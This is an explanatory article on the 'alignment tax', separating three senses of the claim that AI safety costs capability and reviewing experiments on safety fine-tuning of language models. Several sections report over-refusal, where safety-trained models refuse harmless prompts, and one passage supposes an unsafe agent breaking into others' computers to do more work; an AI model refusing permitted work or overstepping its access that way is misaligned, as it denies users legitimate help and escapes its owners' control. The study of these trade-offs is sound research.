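# Three meanings of the trade-off between AI safety and AI capability

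## Three different claims that safety costs capability

The common claim that "safety costs capability" in artificial intelligence can mean three different things. Capability is how well a system performs tasks that people want done. Safety is how far it avoids serious harm, whether from people misusing it or from the system pursuing aims of its own. At a company that builds language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, an engineer who trains the models would take the claim to mean that safety training lowers test scores, so that a model solves fewer mathematics problems afterward. The research director would take it to mean that employing researchers to study how models go wrong leaves less of the budget for building a stronger one. The sales director would take it to mean that the company loses customers to competitors because its careful product refuses too many ordinary requests.

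Any one of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. Researchers have obscured this by using one term, "alignment tax" (or "safety tax"), for all three losses. The term means what developers give up by building a safe system instead of an unsafe one.

### Training, benchmarks and the Pareto frontier

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps so that the model does better on an objective, which is a measure its developers have chosen. Most of the computing goes into pretraining, where the objective is to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in text from the internet. A model that does this well has learned a lot about language and many facts. But Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions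 with human feedback* that predicting a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely".

So developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it for a shorter time on a smaller and more selective set of material. Ouyang's team at OpenAI fine-tuned the company's model GPT-3 in three steps. First, hired labellers wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. The labellers then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a separate reward model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the team trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model would score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the team named the resulting models InstructGPT. RLHF is a method of alignment, which means bringing a system's behaviour into line with what people intend. Alignment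 overlaps with safety but is broader, since people usually intend a system to be helpful as well as harmless.

Developers measure the effects of training with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. GPQA, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions that require doctoral-level knowledge, and the score is the share of right answers. A safety benchmark can work the same way, so a tester might give the model a thousand harmful questions and count the harmful answers.

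Two scores trade off when raising one means lowering the other. Suppose a developer can choose among four versions of a model, all trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computing.

| Version | Mathematics problems solved | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 75% | 80% |
| C | 60% | 95% |
| D | 65% | 70% |

A, B and C make up the Pareto frontier, the set of options at which nobody can improve one score without worsening the other. Going from A to B raises safety by twenty points and lowers capability by five, while going from B to C raises safety by another fifteen points and lowers capability by fifteen. Version D lies inside the frontier, since switching from D to B raises both scores by ten points.

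In the example, a developer who switches from D to C gains twenty-five points of safety, loses five of capability, and may well report that safety costs capability. The loss is real, but it doesn't show that the developer had to give up capability to gain safety, because B was safer and more capable than D. A frontier also depends on the methods people know at the time. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of keeping a model's old abilities during RLHF, and found that averaging the parameters from before and after RLHF gave a better frontier than nearly all the others. The averaged models still gave up some reward to retain some ability, so averaging improved the trade-off but did not remove it.

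### The three propositions

The engineer's claim is within-run conflict. Fix a starting model, a computing budget, a set of training methods, one measure of safety and one of capability. Let $C^*(s)$ be the highest capability score that any of the available training runs can reach while keeping the safety score at $s$ or above. There is within-run conflict between a lower safety level $s_1$ and a higher one $s_2$ when

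$$C^*(s_2) < C^*(s_1).$$

In the example, $C^*(60) = 80$ and $C^*(80) = 75$. A stricter safety floor can never raise $C^*$ in any model, because it only removes options. The trade-off claim therefore needs evidence that $C^*$ falls over the range of safety that someone cares about, and of how much it falls. If $C^*$ stays flat over that range, the extra safety requires no loss of capability.

The research director's claim is about research-resource competition. Let $R_s$ be the money, people or computing power that go to safety research, and $R_c$ what goes to capability research. The director claims that when $R_s$ rises, $R_c$ is lower than it would otherwise have been, or vice versa. This follows by arithmetic if the total is fixed. People disagree about whether it is fixed, that is, whether the donor who pays for a safety laboratory would otherwise have paid for a bigger model, and whether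 the people who work there would otherwise have built one.

The sales director claims a competitiveness gap, meaning that a safe design performs worse, costs more or arrives later than the rival designs a buyer could choose instead. Daniel Kokotajlo made this three-way distinction in AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness*.

| | Within-run conflict | Research-resource competition | Competitiveness gap |
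|---|---|---|---|
| What people trade | One model's safety score against its capability score | Inputs to safety research against inputs to capability research | The safety of a design against its standing beside rival designs |
| Who chooses | The team that trains the model | Research directors, funders, and researchers choosing a job | Developers deciding what to sell, and their customers |
| Unit of loss | Benchmark points | Money, working years, computing time | Performance, price or months of delay, and through them customers |
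| Time scale | One training run | Budget rounds and careers | A generation of products |
| Baseline | The best model that the same start and budget allow at a lower level of safety | The capability budget as it would have been without the safety spending | The rival products available at the same time |
| What would refute it | A run that reaches the higher safety level and still matches the best capability score at the lower one | Safety spending that grows while capability spending stays where it would have been anyway | A safe design that equals its rivals in performance, cost and date |

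Some of these baselines are easier to find than others. An engineer can rerun the training with less weight on safety and compare the results. A salesperson can look at a competitor's product, though it will differ in much besides safety. Nobody can look up the budget a company would have had if it had hired no safety researchers. This may help explain why "alignment tax", which began as a name for every kind of extra cost, now means lost benchmark points in most technical papers.

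### From added time to lost points

The idea predates the metaphor of a tax. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that aligning an advanced AI takes longer because it needs "extra code and extra testing" and rules out the fastest way of doing things. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) He compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every corner, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. He claimed that the careful project would normally need at least 50% more time, or two years more, whichever is less. He supported this with analogies (space probes that nobody can repair after launch, NASA software at a hundred times the usual cost per line) and a list of precautions the project would probably need.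 These make a delay plausible but do not measure it, so the 50% figure is a judgement.

Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, spoke of a tax in a 2019 talk at an effective altruism conference. An entry based on the talk on the EA Forum, the movement's online forum, defines the tax as "the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI". Christiano described two ways to deal with it. One is to pay the tax, by persuading companies and governments to bear the extra cost or by helping them coordinate so that nobody has to bear it alone. The other is to reduce the tax, by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align.

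That definition covers any kind of cost. The parallel entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, lists "increased developer time, extra compute, or decreased performance". But the same entry describes the extreme cases only in terms of performance, with "No Tax" meaning that no performance is lost and "Max Tax" meaning that all of it is.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested the narrower sense, the worry that alignment "may impose a 'tax' on performance" and leave aligned models weaker than raw ones. They used a minimal method of alignment, placing a text of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant before each task, and ran the evaluations with and without it. The text took little time to write and required no training, so lower scores were almost the only tax it could impose.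 On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did worse with the added text, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a test of word prediction, models of every size did slightly worse. They reported these results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" and warned that heavier methods might still impose a tax.

The InstructGPT paper contains all three meanings. Ouyang and colleagues use "alignment tax" for the model's lower scores on public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning and translation. Later, in a discussion of resources, they describe the tax as "an additional cost for aligning the model". Training the largest InstructGPT models took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total calculation) for the imitation stage and 60 for the final version, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues also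 make a point about competition, warning that developers may deploy unaligned models rather than adopt a technique with a high tax. The extra computing was small from the outset, even though the drop in scores was noticeable until the team changed its training procedure.

From 2023 the technical papers mostly keep to the scores. Lin and colleagues equate the alignment tax with "forgetting pretrained abilities". Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as a subtraction:

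$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ the model after it. *SAVeR²* (2026) has the same subtraction for reasoning tests alone, with the rule that no tax exists if the score holds or rises. Some later authors have forgotten the older sense altogether: according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Askell's group were the first to study the alignment tax. The wider sense has not quite died out, though. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) a low safety tax means both little loss of general capability and a method that is simple to implement.

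The result of the subtraction depends on which models one compares. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, on a thousand safety examples. With examples that refuse at once, average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, while the share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%. With examples that reason at length before refusing, accuracy fell only to 56.3%, and harmful answers only to 30.8%. Both results are taxes when compared with the reasoning model. But developers had made that reasoning model from an ordinary one, which scored 40.8% on the same benchmarks and gave harmful answers 16.7% of the time. Compared with the ordinary model, the model that scored 56.3% is more than fifteen points more capable but less safe, which is the opposite of a safety tax.

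The choice of test matters as much, so a single figure for the alignment tax means little without its benchmark. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the same kind of fine-tuning left one task (extracting information from text) intact, lowered the score on another by about 3.5 points, and ruined performance on a third task. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found a severe loss of calibration (the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right), which accuracy tests do not detect.

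*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) makes a more basic mistake. It defines the safety tax as the phenomenon that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance", which assumes a loss that should be measured. Askell's larger models had already improved on the programming tests, and this definition has no room for such a result, even as a tax of zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, gives the better advice to measure safety and usefulness together without assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

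### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, kept the broad sense of "alignment tax". In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he counts "any additional cost" of aligning a system as a tax and sorts these taxes into three kinds.

A performance tax is a drop in performance on some capability, from level $Z$ in the unaligned model to a lower level $Z'$ in the aligned one. One can also express it as the extra computing needed to recover the lost performance. Leike defines the tax separately for each capability, so a model can get worse at translation and better at something else.

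A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning a model, such as researchers' time, computing and labellers' pay. His "pretty rough" estimate for InstructGPT is 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop. The InstructGPT paper gives a figure of 2%, presumably because it counts only the computing for the final training runs and leaves out salaries and software. He adds that most of the development tax does not grow with the size of the model.

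A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to align a pretrained model well enough to release it. For GPT-3, this was about nine months. By the time he wrote, OpenAI could do the same work within three months because it could reuse data and code. He doubts the saving will last, since more capable models will at some point need methods that do not yet exist.

Leike's taxes only partly match the three propositions. They all come from aligning one system, and he measures each against that same system left unaligned.

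A performance tax resembles within-run conflict, but it compares two particular models, while within-run conflict is a claim about every model that training could have produced. For example, the first version of InstructGPT's training procedure carried a performance tax on several public tests. When the team mixed some of the original pretraining text back in, most of the tax disappeared, and the labellers liked the answers as much as before. So most of the tax came from the procedure, and only the remainder could be due to within-run conflict.

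A time-to-deployment tax is close to the date component of a competitiveness gap, and to Yudkowsky's added time. But the length of a company's delay doesn't determine whether it deploys before its competitors; it could wait nine months and still be first. Leike says that his taxes discourage alignment even without a competitor, because customers pay less for a weaker model and delay postpones sales. He also describes a heavy performance tax that creates no competitiveness gap, on AI systems that a laboratory uses for alignment research. These systems don't compete for customers, so he thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold tax might be acceptable, depending on how much work they have to do.

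Leike's scheme has no category for research-resource competition. The development tax comes closest, especially when Leike suggests that the tax on AGI should include the work of the whole alignment research community, which would be needed only once if someone found a solution that held for systems of any strength. But a development tax measures how many resources alignment takes, without showing whether they came from capability research. A company that raises extra money from investors to pay its labellers can have the same development tax as one that moves a team to alignment from its next large model, but only the second company has taken resources away from capability research.

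## Conflict between safety and capability within one training run

Within-run conflict is the easiest of the three propositions to test, but people report it on very different grounds. Some have seen the safety and capability objectives push a model's parameters in opposing directions at a single training step. Others have seen a benchmark score fall after safety training. Neither observation shows that $C^*$ falls as the safety floor rises, which would mean that no available method could have preserved the score.

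### From a single step to the frontier

A training step moves the parameters a short way along a gradient, the direction in which an objective improves fastest. Let $g_s$ be the gradient for safety and $g_r$ the gradient for reasoning. Each is a list with one number per parameter, and their inner product $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. When it is positive, a small step toward safety also improves reasoning. When it is negative, the gradients conflict. *SAVeR²* compares a step on both objectives with a step on reasoning alone and derives the reasoning performance lost at step $t$:

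$$\Delta_t^{\text{tax}} = -\eta\,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle + O(\eta^2),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step and the last term is negligible when $\eta$ is small.

A gradient conflict is weak evidence of a trade-off. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are $g_r = (1, 0)$ for reasoning and $g_s = (-1, 2)$ for safety. Their inner product is $-1$, so a small step along $g_s$ damages reasoning. But a small step along $(1, 2)$ improves both objectives, because its inner product with $g_r$ is 1 and with $g_s$ is 3. Some small step improves both unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. Even exact opposition shows a conflict only near the current model, and a different training run might have reached a better one.

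*SAVeR²* uses this freedom. Whenever the gradients conflict, the method removes the part of the safety gradient that points against reasoning:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r.$$

In the example, $\tilde g_s$ is $(0, 2)$, which still improves safety and doesn't change reasoning. The proof caps the total loss of reasoning at a sum of terms that shrink with the square of the step size. That cap is above zero, so the claim of "effectively eliminating the safety tax" is stronger than what the proof shows. The cap also applies only to the reasoning objective used in training, so it doesn't cover abilities that the training problems don't exercise.

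Over a whole run, the usual way to combine the objectives is a weighted sum,

$$\max_\theta\ (1-\lambda)\,C(\theta) + \lambda\,S(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $C$ and $S$ are the capability and safety scores, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. A larger $\lambda$ never makes the best solution less safe, and never makes it more capable. If a single model is best on both scores, every weight in between selects it and nobody has to give anything up.

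Weighted sums can also hide intermediate options, making a choice look starker than it is. In the earlier example, version A solved 80% of the mathematics problems and refused 60% of the harmful requests, while C solved 60% and refused 95%. Suppose version B, which refused 80%, had solved only 66% of the problems instead of 75%. B would still lie on the frontier, since neither A nor C beats it on both scores. But B would not be the best choice under any value of $\lambda$, so a team that tried every weight would find only A and C.

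A constraint avoids that blind spot. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, minimise a loss $L_S$ that measures unsafe behaviour, subject to a floor on capability:

$$\min_\theta\ L_S(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\theta) \ge C(\theta_0) - \epsilon.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the model before safety training and $\epsilon$ is the drop in capability the developer will tolerate. This is the definition of $C^*$ with the two scores swapped. It doesn't presuppose a conflict either, because the safest model might meet the capability floor.

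What experimenters mostly report is the before-and-after difference $C(\theta_0) - C(\theta_1)$, where $\theta_1$ is the model after safety training. If $\theta_1$ has safety score $s_1$, the difference splits into two parts:

$$C(\theta_0) - C(\theta_1) = \big[C(\theta_0) - C^*(s_1)\big] + \big[C^*(s_1) - C(\theta_1)\big].$$

The first bracket is the unavoidable loss, the capability that even the best available run would lose to reach the same level of safety. The second is the shortfall of the method actually used, which can't be negative. An experiment measures only their total. A measured loss of thirty points might be entirely shortfall, so it sets an upper limit on the unavoidable loss but no lower limit. Finding a better method lowers the upper limit, but experiments can't show that no better method exists.

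Equal scores before and after safety training don't rule out a trade-off, because the model might have scored higher still if the developer had spent the same computing on capability alone. This matters for *SAVeR²*, which trains models on mathematics and programming problems alongside the safety material, but whose main results compare them with base models that received no extra training in either.

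### The argument from all possible agents

Some people argue for a trade-off without using measurements. They say that if an agent (a system that pursues a goal) achieves its goal safely, there is almost always another agent that achieves more of that goal unsafely. In their view, developers' desire to achieve goals therefore pushes them toward unsafe systems and conflicts with their desire for safety. For example, if one system searches for new medicines on computers its owners have rented, an equally skilled system that also broke into other people's computers could test more compounds.

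Part of this argument is trivially true. Safe agents are a subset of all agents, so the best agent overall is at least as good as the best safe one. The stronger claim is that a better agent exists and is unsafe. This is probably also true if any agent counts. But it is just as plausible that for almost any unsafe agent, some safe agent achieves more, for instance because it knows more chemistry and has rented more computers. Both claims can be true because neither holds the budget or the methods fixed, whereas the claim that safety and capability conflict within one training run is about what happens when both are fixed.

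To show that safety and capability conflict when the starting model and budget are fixed, one would have to show that the safety floor rules out the most capable model. Whether it does depends on the goal. A model could answer every harmful request with the same refusal and treat all other requests exactly as before. Its score on a mathematics test couldn't change, because no mathematics problem is a harmful request. So a refusal score and a mathematics score don't necessarily conflict. Training can still make them conflict, because the same parameters handle both kinds of request and a change made for one can disturb the other. A conflict that no method could remove would have to come from something else, such as requests that nobody can classify as harmful or harmless from the text alone.

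The trade-off may also depend on how capable the agents are. If nearly all agents are safe below some threshold of capability, and a growing share are unsafe above it, then experiments on weak models can't settle what happens with strong ones. People who accept the general argument still need to find out where the line between safe and unsafe lies, as some of its proponents conclude.

### Forgetting

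The oldest explanation for lost scores is forgetting. Safety training changes parameters that other abilities also depend on, and a model can lose an ability because nothing in the new training maintains it. The InstructGPT team recovered most of the lost performance by mixing pretraining text back into training, as one would expect if forgetting were the cause. Lin and colleagues found losses consistently across their benchmarks. Besides averaging, they tried several known remedies for forgetting, including penalties for moving away from the old model and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and freezes the rest.

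The best evidence for forgetting comes from a comparison that Niu and colleagues included only as a baseline. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to prefer the better of two answers, where "better" meant safer in one run and more helpful in another. The model solved 75.4% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, before training, 62.6% after the safety run and 60.0% after the helpfulness run. It complied with 7.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, before training, 5.7% after the safety run and 57.3% after the helpfulness run. Because the helpfulness run lowered the mathematics score slightly more while making the model far less safe, the loss of mathematics was not caused by the model becoming safer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size, lost less than 1.5 points in either run, so the forgetting also depends on the model.

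The remedy that Niu's team proposes is to restrict where training may change the model. A language model consists largely of matrices, each of which multiplies its input by a table of weights $W$. The team ran 1,000 prompts about common sense, mathematics and programming through the original model and collected the inputs that each matrix received in a table $K$. A change $\Delta$ with $\Delta K = 0$ lies in what mathematicians call the null space, and it leaves the outputs for those prompts as they were:

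$$(W + \Delta)K = WK.$$

At each step, the method projects the safety gradient onto changes of this kind. In practice, hardly any direction satisfies the condition exactly, so the method also allows directions that the prompts barely use, which makes the protection approximate.

The method cut compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench to 0.2% for Llama and from 13.8% to 0.5% for Qwen. On seven general benchmarks, none of Qwen's scores dropped by more than 0.05 points, and some rose. Llama lost 2.9 points on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, although the paper's text reports the largest drop as 2.67%. On each of the other six benchmarks, Llama either improved or lost less than one point. A rival method made Qwen almost as safe on HarmBench but cut its score on MATH, a collection of hard mathematics problems, from 74.8% to 37.2%.

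This result supports only limited conclusions, partly because both models were chat models that their makers had already trained to refuse most harmful requests, which left little safety to add. The method also still involves a trade-off. Collecting $K$ from 2,000 prompts instead of 500 preserved more of the model's general ability but left it less safe, because protecting more prompts leaves fewer directions in which training can change the model.

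*SAVeR²* starts from less safe reasoning models, all versions of DeepSeek-R1. At three model sizes, the average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge barely changed, while the average score on its safety tests rose steeply.

| Parameters | General average before | General average after | Safety average before | Safety average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 | 31.0 | 82.7 |
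| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 92.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 94.3 |

Some individual scores changed more than the averages. The model with seven billion parameters lost six points on the programming test LiveCodeBench and gained fewer than three in total on the other four tests. For the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the main comparison includes only one general test, the knowledge test MMLU. Its score there fell from 86.6 to 85.3. Removing the gradient projection from the seven-billion-parameter model lowered its score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, by 2.5 points and its LiveCodeBench score by 1.2. So the projection helped, but accounts for only a modest part of the difference between this method and the ones that lose ten points or more.

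### Training data from another model

Most safety examples for reasoning models are written by a different model or by a person. A model that learns to imitate them also picks up an unfamiliar way of reasoning, which may be why its answers to other questions get worse. Huang and colleagues found a hint of this. They used two sets of safety examples. The DirectRefusal examples refuse at once, while the SafeChain examples reason at length and came from a model in the DeepSeek-R1 family. Besides the model described earlier, they trained two others and tested them on GPQA.

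| Model | GPQA: before | after DirectRefusal | after SafeChain | Harmful answers: before | after DirectRefusal | after SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

DeepSeek32B lost only one point when trained on the SafeChain examples. Its own reasoning came from the same family as those examples, and Huang's team guessed that the familiar style explained the small loss. LIMO32B lost eight points when trained on SafeChain and became no safer. The untouched model was better on both measures, so this result doesn't show capability being traded for safety. Huang's team nonetheless writes that a trade-off seems "unavoidable" in its own pipeline, in which developers train for reasoning first and for safety afterward. Each safety run made five passes over a thousand examples and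 took at most fifteen minutes, so the experiments were far from a search for the best available method.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* tested the guess directly. The researchers had a model with seven billion parameters rewrite each safety example in its own words. They kept the original text when a rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) or commented on the instructions. Then they trained one copy of the model on the original examples and another on the rewritten ones. Before this training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and answered 38.3% of harmful prompts safely.

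| Safety examples | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Share of the loss recovered | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

With R1-ACT, rewriting the examples recovered more than half of the lost reasoning without reducing safety, so at least that much of the loss came from the wording of the data. With DirectRefusal, rewriting recovered more but lowered safety by about three points. It helped little with STAR-1, a carefully filtered dataset. All three runs still ended at least nine points below the starting model, and mismatched wording evidently doesn't explain the remaining loss.

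The absolute scores in this experiment may understate what the models can do. The ordinary chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 19.2% of the problems in MATH500, but Niu's team measured 74.8% for the same model on MATH, the larger set from which those problems come. The gap suggests that the test procedure marks many correct solutions as failures, perhaps because it limits the length of answers or uses a strict rule for recognising the final one. Some of the apparent loss of reasoning ability may therefore be a change in how the model presents its answers.

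### Learning from its own answers

Rewritten examples are still fixed texts that the model must reproduce. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that this is a separate cause of the loss. Training is off-policy when a model learns from texts prepared in advance, even if it wrote them itself, and on-policy when it learns from the answers it is producing at that stage of training. The difference could matter because the start of an answer largely determines whether the model complies. Fu's team gave a small model 500 harmful prompts and compared its word choices with and without instructions to be safe. The choices differed most within the first ten tokens of the answer, where the model without the instructions tended to open with words like "Sure" or "Here", and much less after the thirtieth. Imitating a whole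 text gives every token equal weight, so most of the training goes into passages unrelated to safety.

In their alternative, a frozen copy of the model acts as a teacher. It receives the prompt together with an extra instruction that favours refusal for harmful prompts and help for harmless ones. The student, which is the model being trained, receives only the prompt and generates its own answer. At every token of that answer, training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Almost nothing changes where the two already agree, so training mostly affects the few tokens that decide between refusal and compliance. The team chose the teacher's instruction from thirty candidates by counting how often each one turned an unsafe answer into a safe one.

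They compared this with ThinkSafe, an off-policy method in which the model also writes its own safety examples. Both methods used prompts from the same collection and adjusted every parameter. They measured general ability as the average score on two mathematics tests, GPQA and two programming tests.

| Model | General score before | After ThinkSafe | After on-policy training | Harmful answers before | After on-policy training |
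|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | 44.3 | 48.0 | 65.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 | 67.8 | 72.0 | 49.2% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 83.3 | 86.6 | 27.3% | 1.9% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2 | 57.6 | 60.9 | 73.3% | 32.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 54.8% | 8.8% |

On-policy training beat ThinkSafe on general ability in every model. In two of the five models, it raised the overall score above the starting point, but the whole gain came from the programming tests, while the mathematics and GPQA scores fell. Both mathematics scores fell in all five models, by less than a point in the best case and by 7 and 12 points in the smallest model. Even where the losses are small, their appearance in all ten comparisons is hard to attribute to chance.

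### Safety material in pretraining

While all of these methods add safety to a finished model, *Alignment Pretraining* adds it while the model is first learning language. The paper trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some of them, roughly one percent of the text consisted of invented documents in which AI systems decline tempting opportunities to deceive people or gain power. The paper then tested each model on scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action in 45% of cases, and the model trained with the extra documents did so in 9%. On scenarios for which nobody had written documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

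After the same assistant training, the model with the extra documents averaged 45% on seven capability benchmarks, and the ordinary model averaged 49%. When the researchers added the documents only in the last tenth or the last hundredth of pretraining, the average was 47%, and most of the gain in alignment remained. At least half of the four-point loss therefore seems to depend on timing. The other half is uncertain because the researchers couldn't repeat any runs to measure how much scores vary by chance. Each run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. They also note that the makers of the standard pretraining text had tuned it for several of these benchmarks, so almost any addition might lower the scores.

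Only this experiment measures whether a model would pursue harmful aims of its own. The others measure how it responds to harmful requests, which is the misuse half of safety. But this experiment has the model choose between two written options, which is very different from acting, and the models are too weak for more realistic tests.

### Keeping a model safe while it learns a task

The conflict can also appear in reverse, when a company trains a safe model for its own task and wants to keep the model safe. SafeLoRA, a method for doing this, compares a model before and after its maker's safety training, takes the difference as the "safe" directions, and projects new changes onto those directions whenever they stray too far. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) compares SafeLoRA with ordinary LoRA on two Llama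 and two Qwen models. For SafeLoRA, it reports the most accurate version and the safest version from all the settings tested. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the task, then the share of harmful answers.

| Model and task | Ordinary LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, school mathematics | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| Llama-8B, science questions | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
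| Qwen-8B, school mathematics | 76.8 / 7.0 | 81.6 / 5.9 | 71.0 / 5.1 |
| Qwen-8B, science questions | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

The study concludes that SafeLoRA makes Llama models safer but less accurate. With Qwen models and school mathematics, it can improve both safety and accuracy, while with Qwen-8B and science questions it makes both worse. A developer who had tested only one model family would have drawn a general conclusion that does not hold for the other.

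The size of the loss also depends on which version a developer picks. With Llama-8B and school mathematics, the safest version is 19 points less accurate than ordinary LoRA. The most accurate version is less than one point below ordinary LoRA and only 0.7 points less safe than the safest version. Reporting only the safest version would therefore suggest a much larger loss of accuracy than nearly the same level of safety requires.

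Some of the safety scores in this study are unreliable, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues discovered when they read the answers. After training on multiple-choice questions, the smaller Qwen model answered even harmful requests with a single letter. The automatic judge rated many of these meaningless answers as unsafe, and the share of "harmful" answers rose from 27% to 49%. SafeLoRA brought the share down to about 5%, partly by keeping the model able to write sentences. The scores therefore overstated both the loss of safety and SafeLoRA's effect on it, because some of what they measured was a loss of capability.

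### Refusing harmless requests

The easiest way for a model to refuse more harmful requests is to refuse more requests of every kind. Mathematics benchmarks don't detect this because math problems don't look harmful. Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *SAVeR²* reports results for several safety methods on the same seven-billion-parameter model.

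| Version of the model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered safely |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 5% | 52% |
| SafeChain | 2% | 59% |
| *SAVeR²*, with extra training on harmless prompts | 22% | 96% |
| STAR-1 | 35% | 94% |
| *SAVeR²*, without that training | 48% | 99% |
| R1-Act | 49% | 79% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 65% | 97% |

Of the seven versions, only SafeChain and the two from *SAVeR²* lie on the frontier. R1-Act, for example, refuses about as many harmless prompts as the *SAVeR²* version without extra training but is twenty points less safe, so most of its over-refusal is due to its method. Along the frontier, every gain in safety comes with more refusals of harmless prompts. The extra training in *SAVeR²* cut those refusals by more than half but lowered safety by three points.

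The safety figures that *SAVeR²* reports alongside the good reasoning scores for the seven-billion-parameter model match those of the version without the extra training. The model that kept its reasoning almost intact therefore seems to be the one that refused nearly half of these harmless prompts, a loss of capability that its general benchmarks didn't measure.

On-policy training has the same side effect. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, all five models refused fewer than 2% of harmless prompts before training and between 4% and 12% afterward. The worst single result came from Qwen3-1.7B, which went from refusing none of the prompts in one harmless set to refusing 21% of them. It was also one of the two models whose general score rose.

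Any method is likely to produce some over-refusal. A worried parent and someone who wants to hurt a person may use exactly the same words to ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. A model given only the text must treat them alike, so whether it answers or refuses, it will be wrong for one of them. Better training can eliminate refusals of harmless requests that only superficially resemble harmful ones, but not refusals caused by this ambiguity. The problem is less common in ordinary use than in the test prompts, because their makers chose them to be confusing.

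### Dangerous abilities that developers remove on purpose

Sometimes the lost ability is dangerous, and the developer intends the loss. For example, a company may release a model that refuses advanced requests about breaking into computer systems, although it could carry them out. The model will then score lower on any benchmark that includes such tasks.

In that case the conflict follows from the definitions. Suppose a share $w$ of the tasks in a benchmark is dangerous. Let $D$ be the fraction of those tasks that the model performs and $G$ the fraction of harmless tasks, so that

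$$C = (1-w)\,G + w\,D.$$

If safety means not performing the dangerous tasks, then $S = 1 - D$, and every increase in $S$ lowers $C$ by $w$ times as much, even if the model stays equally good at everything else. If 5% of the tasks are dangerous and the model used to perform 80% of them, refusing them all lowers $C$ by four percentage points. No training method can or should avoid this loss. Any drop in $G$ is unintended, so a fair report would give $D$ and $G$ separately.

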